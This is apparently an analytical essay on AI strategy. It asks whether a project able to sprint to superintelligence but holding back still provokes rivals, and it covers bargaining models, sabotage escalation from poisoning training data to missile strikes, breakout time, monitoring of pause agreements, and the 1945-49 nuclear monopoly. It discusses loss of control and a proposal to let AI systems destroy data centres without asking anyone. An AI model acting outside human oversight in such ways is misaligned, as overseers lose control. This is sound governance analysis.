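This reserve can grow while a project waits. AI chip production roughly doubles every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Suppose A's stock of chips also doubles every year, and its full speed rises in proportion. The next table shows how long A would need to finish if it switched to full speed at different points.

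| When A switches to full speed | After slow progress, with its original chips | After slow progress, with chips doubling yearly | After a complete pause, with chips doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| After one year | 2 months | 1 month | 6 weeks |
| After two years | 1 month | 1 week | 3 weeks |

Even if A pauses completely for two years, it ends up needing much less time to finish. More chips ease the shortage of experiments as well as the shortage of researchers, so a bottleneck in computing power alone doesn't undo this effect. Training time or duplicated work among millions of AI researchers might undo it. A one-week sprint leaves no time for a full training run, so the shortest times in the table are probably unrealistic.

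A project that holds back can keep the ability to leap while its chips do other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If a company can move chips off a restricted programme within a week, it can probably move them back about as quickly.

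Ideas can pile up too, for example when a project tests new algorithms on small models but never builds them into a large one, or when outsiders publish methods it has not yet used. The reserve shrinks only if the project uses it along the way. Whether this makes pausing a bad idea depends partly on what everyone else does with the extra time.

### A project may not know its own ability

Existing data on r come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas and how much from more chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when computing power is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce. If growth in chips has raised r, then r will be lower in a project with a fixed stock of them. On the other hand, most estimates leave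 out post-training enhancements, and including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would help more than further modelling. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much smaller budgets reduce what they discover, and checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Very few organisations could afford the second kind of test at full scale. A project like A could, but the results would still describe a mix of human and AI researchers. The standard model has been checked mostly against economies where research grows by a few percent a year, not against a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

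A project could find out directly by running the loop and timing it. If the first doubling takes one month, the second takes 27 days at an r of 1.2 and 36 days at an r of 0.8. Nobody can measure software quality precisely enough to be very confident about a difference of nine days. By the fifth doubling the difference is clear, at 19 days against 61, but the project's software is then 32 times as good as when it started, so the test would have used up part of the leap. Even a clear result would not show how far the loop goes, because r must eventually fall below one and nobody knows when.

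The ability test compares A's full-speed time with the outsiders' response time, and both are uncertain. Suppose A is confident that its first doubling would take two weeks and that a thousandfold gain would be enough. It would need about 13 weeks at r = 1.2, 20 weeks at r = 1, and 49 weeks at r = 0.8, while outsiders need about 22 weeks to respond. Current estimates of r allow all three values, so A's own managers could not say with much confidence whether they were holding back a fast takeoff or a slow one.

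## Why might rivals react to the ability before it is used?

Outsiders know even less than A's managers about whether A could take off fast, and they may have to decide sooner than the managers do. At full speed, A would finish two months before anyone else could respond. To respond in time, a rival has to start at least two months before the sprint begins, while A is still holding back and its progress looks slow. The rival must therefore base its decision only on what it thinks A could do and what it expects A to choose.

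This is the main argument that ability sets the strategic situation. A rival could use those months to spy on A, build up its own project or cut its response time, so the argument does not imply that anyone will bomb A's data centres. Whatever the rival does, it will be reacting to a takeoff that has not happened and may never happen.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists developed a version of this argument to explain war, without AI in mind. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some deal should always leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

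States find it especially hard to make binding promises when one of them is about to become much stronger. The rising state would promise to treat the other decently to avoid a war, and the other would accept if it could rely on the promise. But both know that nobody could enforce the promise once the balance of power had shifted. The state losing relative power may therefore fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

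On Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think badly of the rival's motives. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have pushed harder whatever its original aims, because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but probably wasn't enough to cause one by itself.

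States often keep their promises because others can punish them for breaking one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that other countries can cut trade and military cooperation with a treaty-breaker, but could do little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. On this view, rivals could accept another country's superintelligence, and might even welcome it if they could be sure of a share in the wealth, but nobody can give them a guarantee that would still hold once that country had superintelligence.

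### How large a shift makes conflict worthwhile

Suppose a leader and a follower divide something worth 1 in each period, and both value a share next period at d times the same share now. With d = 0.9, everything from now on is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The leader wins with probability p if they fight now and p' if they fight next period or later. A fight reduces the follower's payoff by c_F and the leader's by c_L, once.

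Fighting now gives the follower (1 − p)/(1 − d) − c_F on average. If it keeps the peace, the leader can hand over at most the entire stake for the current period, worth 1. From the next period on, the leader could get p'/(1 − d) − c_L by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves the follower at most (1 − p')/(1 − d) + c_L, which it discounts by d. So it prefers to fight now if

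(1 − p)/(1 − d) − c_F > 1 + d·[(1 − p')/(1 − d) + c_L],

which simplifies to

d·p' − p > (1 − d)(c_F + d·c_L).

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a general condition for when peace breaks down. Roughly, this happens when the leader's power grows by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. Putting one-off costs into the condition gives exactly the line above. Where Powell simplifies a similar case, the printed result leaves out the leader's costs. That looks like a slip, and it makes no difference when both sides value the future almost as much as the present.

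Suppose a period is three months, the time A needs to make the leap at full speed, and A has an even chance of winning a conflict now and a 95% chance after the leap, so p = 0.5 and p' = 0.95. Then d·p' − p is 0.355, and the follower prefers to fight if c_F + 0.9·c_L is below 3.55, which is about a third of the whole stake. In Fearon's version the leader makes all the demands, so the follower fights in more cases. It would fight whenever its own costs were below 4, however much the fight cost the leader.

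If a project needs 36 months and cannot go faster, and its chance of winning climbs evenly from 0.5 to 0.95, that chance is only 0.5375 after the first quarter. Since 0.9 × 0.5375 is less than 0.5, the follower would not fight even if fighting had no costs. A more patient follower, with d = 0.99, would fight this project if the costs were less than about 3% of the stake, but would fight a project that can sprint if they were less than 44%. A project that can sprint but holds back makes the same progress in that quarter as the slow one, so the follower's much stronger reason to attack it comes only from its unused ability.

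This assumes that the leader, A, is certain to exploit its strength. A would first have to choose to go at full speed, and then choose to use the result against its rivals. Let q be the probability the follower assigns to A doing both. If the follower expects the balance to stay the same unless A does both, p + q(p' − p) replaces p'.

| Believed chance that the leader would exploit its strength (q) | Leader's expected chance of winning later | The follower prefers conflict if c_F + 0.9·c_L is below |
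|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 3.55 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| 30% | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| 12% | 0.554 | Never |

The threat therefore exists only because A has the ability, and its size depends on what followers believe A intends. If A could not leap, p' would equal p, and no amount of suspicion would make conflict worthwhile in this model. If A can leap, a follower that thinks A is 30% likely to exploit the result will accept a fifth of the losses to stop A that a follower certain of it would accept.

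But Fearon's argument suggests that q will often be high. Exploiting one's strength can mean just driving a harder bargain over trade or borders, which most governments would do if they could. A rising state can avoid attack by giving up some of its new strength, as Fearon notes, but a project that merely goes slowly hasn't given up any.

The model also treats every conflict as a fight for the whole stake, whereas sabotage usually only delays the leader. The follower can expect about half of each period's stake while the two sides are level, and about a twentieth after the leap. If the follower is sure the leader would exploit its strength, postponing the leap by three periods gains it roughly 1.1 times one period's stake. It might lose less than that by launching a covert cyberattack, but it would lose far more in a war.

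### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage a rival's project to gain sole control of superintelligence before it is finished. They argue that the threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

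Rivals could attack a project in escalating steps. Spies would first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil its training data or degrade its training runs. After that would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the milder steps would usually be enough, and that a leader could do little to protect itself, since burying its data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the total cost into the hundreds of billions.

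Rivals have reason to act whether or not the leader would keep control of a superintelligence, because either case threatens them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely outcome if people start a full-speed loop of automated AI research. In the model, q therefore has to cover the leader's engineering as well as its intentions, so q could be high even for a government that everyone trusts to behave decently.

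This scheme does not clearly cover a project that holds back, because the threat of sabotage is meant for states that make a bid for dominance, and A is not making one. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve customers. But a company can move computing power between uses within about a week, as OpenAI did, so inspectors who find a data centre serving customers learn little about how it will be used a month later.

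But prepared sabotage could make rivals more patient. Rivals who keep an attack ready and watch A closely enough to respond within two months can wait until A starts a three-month sprint and still act before it finishes, so they don't need to strike early. They have to respond faster as A advances, though, because the sprint keeps getting shorter.

Punishing the leader after its AI project finishes is unlikely to work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear standoff in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is the cost of acting. As π falls towards zero, the prize needed grows without limit. For AI, the model assumes that a state which builds an AI that obeys it will dominate completely,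 leaving its rival nothing to retaliate with. The threat of retaliation that kept the nuclear peace therefore has no equivalent here, and rivals can act only before the project finishes.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They usually say that the first state to get there will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a leap that is extremely rapid, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one, and that destroys other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the prospect of such a leap would give those states a strong reason to attack beforehand.

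On one view, a racing state might avoid an attack by its rivals in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying makes matters worse for the leader, because rivals who can steal its research keep up with it, and those who can't may have to use force.

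Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of game models for the research organisation RAND, also finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

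The result depends on racing alone being worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), however, give a payoff table that values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. With those values, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The two authors still oppose racing, because a state's behaviour affects whether its rivals race, and they add that their table may understate the danger of catastrophe.

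A can fall into the trap even though it is not racing, because Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about timing still applies. Rivals would have to attack before the superintelligence exists, because if they could still deter the leader afterwards, its advantage would not be decisive. A's slow pace reassures them only if they expect it to last. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is plausible for a huge purpose-built facility, but less so for a company that could make the leap with chips it already uses for other work.

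### Would anyone really attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and judges the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from getting one. B is six months from human-level AI, so if A holds back, B becomes the rising power, and A may then have a motive to strike B to keep its monopoly.

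Oscar Delaney's IAPS analysis estimates the probability of each step in the MAIM argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay the American effort by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. Only the first two bear on whether a rival would react, and their combined chance is about 42%. That figure assumes the United States is heading for superintelligence, so it should be lower for a project that is visibly holding back.

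China might hold off because it feared retaliation, or because it thought it could catch up by stealing the model. It would also have trouble deciding when to act, because a project can add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event. The timing is even less clear for an ability that grows while unused, since everyone, including A, may miss the day when A first becomes able to finish within five months. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

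A threat that rests on vulnerability could also tempt someone to carry it out. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that conflict becomes less attractive and progress can continue. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because protection could encourage a bid for monopoly. Each proposal might be right for different projects. Resilience calms a rivalry when both projects could ride out an attack, but if only A could, B loses its main way of stopping a sprint.

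### Would the leap be decisive?

If A's leap would not let it dominate anyone, its rivals have much less to fear. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon before their owners noticed. States can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. In the model, these surviving warheads lower p' and raise the cost of any fight. If the leap raised the leader's chance of winning to 70% instead of 95%, even a follower sure that the leader would exploit its strength would fight only if the costs came to less than 1.3, and a nuclear exchange would cost far more.

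But surviving missiles protect a country better against invasion than against the peace that Fearon describes. China could threaten nuclear war to prevent an occupation, but hardly to stop American firms from taking over its export markets. Even a leap that left every arsenal intact might make the country behind much poorer and less influential, and its government might consider that reason enough for sabotage.

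Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt, that no single step in AI may be decisive. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have only a slight edge over rivals at level 29. They also mention evidence that countries have usually been slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military power. Rivals could also shrink a lead by stealing the model, since AI companies are generally thought to be at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level security scale. Level 5 means they could withstand the most determined attacks by states.

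These points make a decisive advantage less likely for a project that advances one step at a time. They apply less to a project that could take many steps in three months, before anybody could steal the later ones. Even a thief who stole A's model during the sprint would need enough chips to run and improve it. So the danger depends on how many steps A could take before its rivals recovered.

Delaney also points out that a state able to beat any rival could still be harmed by the confrontation. It might decide against one because it would distract from explosive growth at home, disrupt valuable trade or put a few of its cities at risk. These concerns would lower q even though the state had the ability.

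### Would rivals know in time?

Rivals can react only to an ability they suspect. Satellites can show them how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing or how good the resulting AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that judging an AI's abilities gets harder once companies keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer. Well-placed spies would help, but Delaney thinks it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to find out who is building it. He also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with that view might have excellent information about A and still not worry.

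Delaney thinks that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. If a project holds back, China may have years to notice but only a few weeks to respond once the project speeds up.

Rivals could also attack a project that could never have leapt. Suppose the follower thinks it 50% likely that A has the ability, and 60% likely that A would exploit it if it did. The chance that A would leap and exploit the result is then 30%, and the follower's limit on costs is 0.72, just as if it were sure of the ability and thought A only 30% likely to exploit it. If inspectors then confirmed that A had the ability, the chance would rise to 60% and the limit to 1.93. Being open about its ability would have made A a more tempting target, unless the inspectors also found reason to think that A would keep holding back.

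## Can a project make its restraint believable?

If A could give its rivals good reason to think it would keep holding back, its intentions would matter to them as much as its ability. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals, drawing on political science research on promises between hostile states.

A promises not to build overwhelming power quickly, whereas in their paper the United States may well build it but promises not to "trample" other countries, meaning that it won't use its AI to threaten their survival. Both promises matter to a rival deciding whether to attack, since a sprint is less alarming if the winner will leave everyone else alone. But a country that never trampled anyone could still drive the hard bargains over trade and borders that Fearon thought declining states fear.

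### Why a promise may not last

Patell and Guest's power shift problem, which Fearon and Powell also described, is that a promise may not bind the leader once it is far stronger. Losing $100 billion would hurt any government today, but might matter little to one whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of good behaviour later, because other countries can still punish bad behaviour.

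The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. In standard signalling models, each state has a fixed "type", which here means how much it wants to dominate its rivals. But governments lose elections, and politicians who stay in office may want more power once they can get it. No official has ever held this kind of power, so rivals may assume that any official would use it against them.

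### Paying to be believed

States often back their promises with costly signals, because an insincere state could make the same promises. Patell and Guest test four kinds of costly signal in a simple game. A leader is either restrained, and gains nothing by trampling its rival, or aggressive, and gains V_D. Only the leader knows which it is. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war in which each side loses c. If the rival holds off, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c.

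A sunk cost, such as the expense of mobilising troops, is one that the leader pays now whatever it does later. Suppose war would cost the leader 3 (c) and trampling its rival would gain it 10 (V_D). A restrained leader would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 13, because it would both avoid the war and trample its rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so paying it doesn't show that the leader is restrained. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, come later but also don't depend on what the leader does, so they don't show restraint either.

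A leader ties its hands by arranging a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its promise. For example, a president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that violating it would ruin the country's reputation. In the game, this works if the penalty is at least V_D, which is 10 here. An aggressive leader then makes the same promise as a restrained one, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions, but it doesn't need to because both kinds of leader keep the promise.

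The threat of a damaged reputation is probably not enough to make a promise of restraint believable. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a country that dominated them.

A reducible cost is one that the leader pays now and can partly recover later, depending on what it does. Bomb shelters are the standard example for threats, because they cost money now but reduce a country's losses if it follows through and goes to war. For a promise of restraint, the United States could place assets with a neutral third party and lose them if it trampled on others' interests. The penalty would then be material and wouldn't depend on anyone's outrage.

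But the deposit would still have to be worth at least V_D, and nobody knows how large V_D would be after a leap. It is also unclear when the United States should get its assets back, since an aggressive government could wait until they were returned and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computer chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely. The United States would keep the chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

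None of this fully solves the type shift problem. The paper's appendix assumes that a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. A rival that keeps the peace then has an expected loss of p times V_B, its loss from being dominated. It holds off only if this is no more than c, its loss from a war, so p must be at most c/V_B. If being dominated would be ten times as bad for it as a war, p must be at most 10%. The appendix seems to skip a step, because a government that turned aggressive would still keep its promise if the penalty exceeded V_D, its gain from domination. It makes more sense to treat p as the chance that later leaders will value domination too much for the penalty to deter them.

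Some weaker measures are available now. The government could have developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, or give key military posts to people with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but a requirement worded like the one in a 2014 bill, which never became law, might not apply. That bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that last more than a week, and a first strike using AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Special rules for such weapons could also backfire by suggesting that the government expects to have them soon.

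### Removing the option

Patell and Guest's strongest remedy is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action taken now that makes trampling impossible later. The United States could build AI systems that can't design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that can but refuse even when their operators ask. Another example is a missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace, even though its target is within range.

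A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear being trampled, whatever it thought of the leader's intentions. This supports the view that ability is what matters, because the only remedy that could fully reassure rivals works by removing the ability. This is true even of the AI that refuses, since its refusal removes an ability its operators would otherwise have.

With a guarantee against trampling, though, a project like A could still take off fast. It could build a superintelligence in three months, and the guarantee would not reassure a rival who expected A to lose control of it.

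Foreclosure guarantees are also very hard to provide. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would need to check every powerful system they knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking most of the large stocks of chips in the country. An AI built for ordinary research could still invent something that its owners could turn into a weapon. A system with the guarantee might also help build a successor without it, unless each generation refused to do so. That refusal would be even harder to arrange, and dangerous if it locked in bad principles.

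### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest accept that reassurance may fail if rivals are convinced that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to trample them, but argue that real rivals are much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. The United States then only has to keep the danger below the level at which a rival would go to war.

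Suppose again that a rival holds off as long as it thinks the risk of being trampled is 10% or less. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds off only if it thinks the chance that the United States would use that advantage to trample it is at most 10%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the United States would use it. A promise that lowered its estimate of that last chance from 60% to 35% would prevent a war, even though the rival would be far from convinced.

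As in the earlier bargaining model, the rival multiplies the chance that the leader could trample it by the chance that the leader would choose to, so a believable promise can reassure the rival as much as real doubt about the leader's ability. But that doubt will shrink as the leader's AI improves. Without it, the rival would again tolerate only a 10% chance of trampling, so a promise that was good enough in the first year might not be good enough in the third. The problem is smaller if rivals expect to catch up eventually, because the promise then only has to last until they do.

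### Breakout time

A's promise to go slowly is easier to check than a promise about how it would use a superintelligence, because a sprint takes time and needs a lot of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case much like A's. An American company has an AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war because it fears an intelligence explosion. The two governments sign a mostly one-sided agreement that lets China verify that American AI development is slow, and China may also get access to older American models.

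Such an agreement can leave A's ability in place if others would notice a sprint in time to stop it. The relevant measure is breakout time, how long an actor that stops holding back needs to reach the dangerous capability. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes basing the limits of an AI pause on this measure, as negotiators did when they tried to keep Iran at least a year from a nuclear bomb. A permitted AI system may be harmless but so good at AI research that a cheat could use it to build a forbidden one before anyone noticed.

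The post recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years because estimates could be badly wrong. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, there would still be time to react, but an estimated one year might turn out to be four months. Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips. But the post estimates that full self-improvement is one to two years away and that the best openly available models are six to eight months behind the leading ones. Models that people have already downloaded can't be recalled, so even destroying every leading model would give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. At the lower end, limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

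*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let countries keep their AI chips, although this might allow one of them to break out quickly. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but it would be much harder to agree on. The draft relies on inspections and enforcement instead. It would also restrict AI research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year, so inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips.

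Any figure for breakout time is still largely a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long an actor would need to reach a given level of AI from different starting points. Governments have hardly begun to discuss verification. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use these talks to prepare verification measures.

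### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Computing power still doubles every six months, which doubles each country's research capacity every year. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so if only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

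During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but the follower's research capacity grows. If the follower starts to cheat after one year, it has twice the capacity it had at the beginning, so it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice cheating and respond, even while both countries keep to the agreement.

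Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. If monitors uncover a breach at a rate of m per month and cheating takes w months to succeed, it goes undetected with probability e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1 + 2.2·e^(−mw) on average. Cheating is therefore no better than the pause once m·w reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

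At the start of the pause, w is 12, and monitors who would take 31 months on average to uncover a breach are enough to deter cheating. They would catch a cheat in time in only about a third of cases, so a country that cheated would probably succeed, but the loss from being caught is large enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. For monitoring, each country will pay at most the 1.5 it gains from the pause, which at Gan's assumed price buys monitors who need 18 months on average to uncover a breach.

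| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average time to uncover a breach that still deters cheating | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. That date depends heavily on the assumptions.

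| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the pause ends too soon for cheating to work |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Responding to a breach takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
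| The leader's own breakout time also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In the last case the follower is still six months behind, but it relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It would close the gap in only 4.4 months, compared with 12.0 in the main case. To deter it, the two countries would have to pay for about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between such rivals could at least begin.

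If the model is roughly right, this is strong evidence that ability matters. Both countries can keep their promises perfectly, and the gap between them can stay unchanged, yet the agreement still fails because of what each could do if it cheated. As Gan points out, the visible gap is therefore a poor measure of how much time a country has to respond.

A project like A would be harder to monitor than Gan's follower. If A could finish a sprint in three months and others could respond to a breach as soon as it was found, monitors would have to find breaches within about eight months on average. With Gan's other numbers, both sides would pay for this only if monitoring cost less than half of what he assumes. If responding took two of the three months, monitoring would have to cost about a seventh of what he assumes.

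Gan chose the values that countries place on each outcome, so the dates are only illustrative. The model also assumes that passing the paused leader gives the follower a lasting advantage. But in his simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, even if the follower cheats from the first day. So cheating is worthwhile only if the follower can use a temporary lead.

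### Would anyone act on a breach?

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other country would respond to what it found. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks, but with the risks from his simulation, racing from the start of the pause brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if both countries pause for the full 36 months. A leader that caught the follower cheating early would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable, and more monitoring doesn't help. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat believable. Under these risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

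Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, discusses a similar weakness. Plan A, which is unrelated to the hypothetical Project A, is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. It would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

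According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. However, the draft treaty notes that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the total grew a hundredfold and up to 1.5% were still unmonitored, those chips could outnumber all the chips that existed at the start.

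Plan A proposes making restraint believable through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted signal. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country detected a breach, it would destroy the other's data centres. This goes further than Patell and Guest's proposal to place chips abroad, because a rival that acted quickly enough would end the sprint as well as punish it.

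Davidson worries most about whether either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the Americans could soon rebuild. The United States might have copied its best models elsewhere by then, so China would suffer enormous losses and still be behind. A government that hesitated for a few days might be too late.

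His possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres when they detect a breach, without asking anyone. Like a foreclosure guarantee, this would remove a choice, in this case the responding country's choice of whether to act. He leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, so that a country that broke the deal would have less computing power to sprint with.

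## What do past cases of unused power show?

Several states and companies have left a powerful ability unused while others decided how to respond, and their cases provide a rough check on models like Gan's. None closely matches Project A, and the best known, the American nuclear monopoly, is among the hardest to interpret.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, may never have amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argues that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. A sceptic replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its factories and much of its army to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. These are only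 forum comments, but the size of the US arsenal supports the sceptic. It held 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures the US government later declassified.

Some people wanted to exploit the American atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

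President Truman did neither. He had few bombs, the Soviet army was large and close to Western Europe, and he did not regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon. One of Grace's readers, following Bostrom, adds that a government would probably decline a gamble with equal chances of world dominance and destruction. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air. It also moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

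Truman's restraint did not slow the Soviet programme. The programme had begun on a small scale during the war, in response to reports of British and American work, before any bomb existed. According to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Stalin reportedly told the project's leaders after Hiroshima and Nagasaki that "the equilibrium has been destroyed" and asked them for a bomb to remove the danger. They delivered one in 1949, although American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

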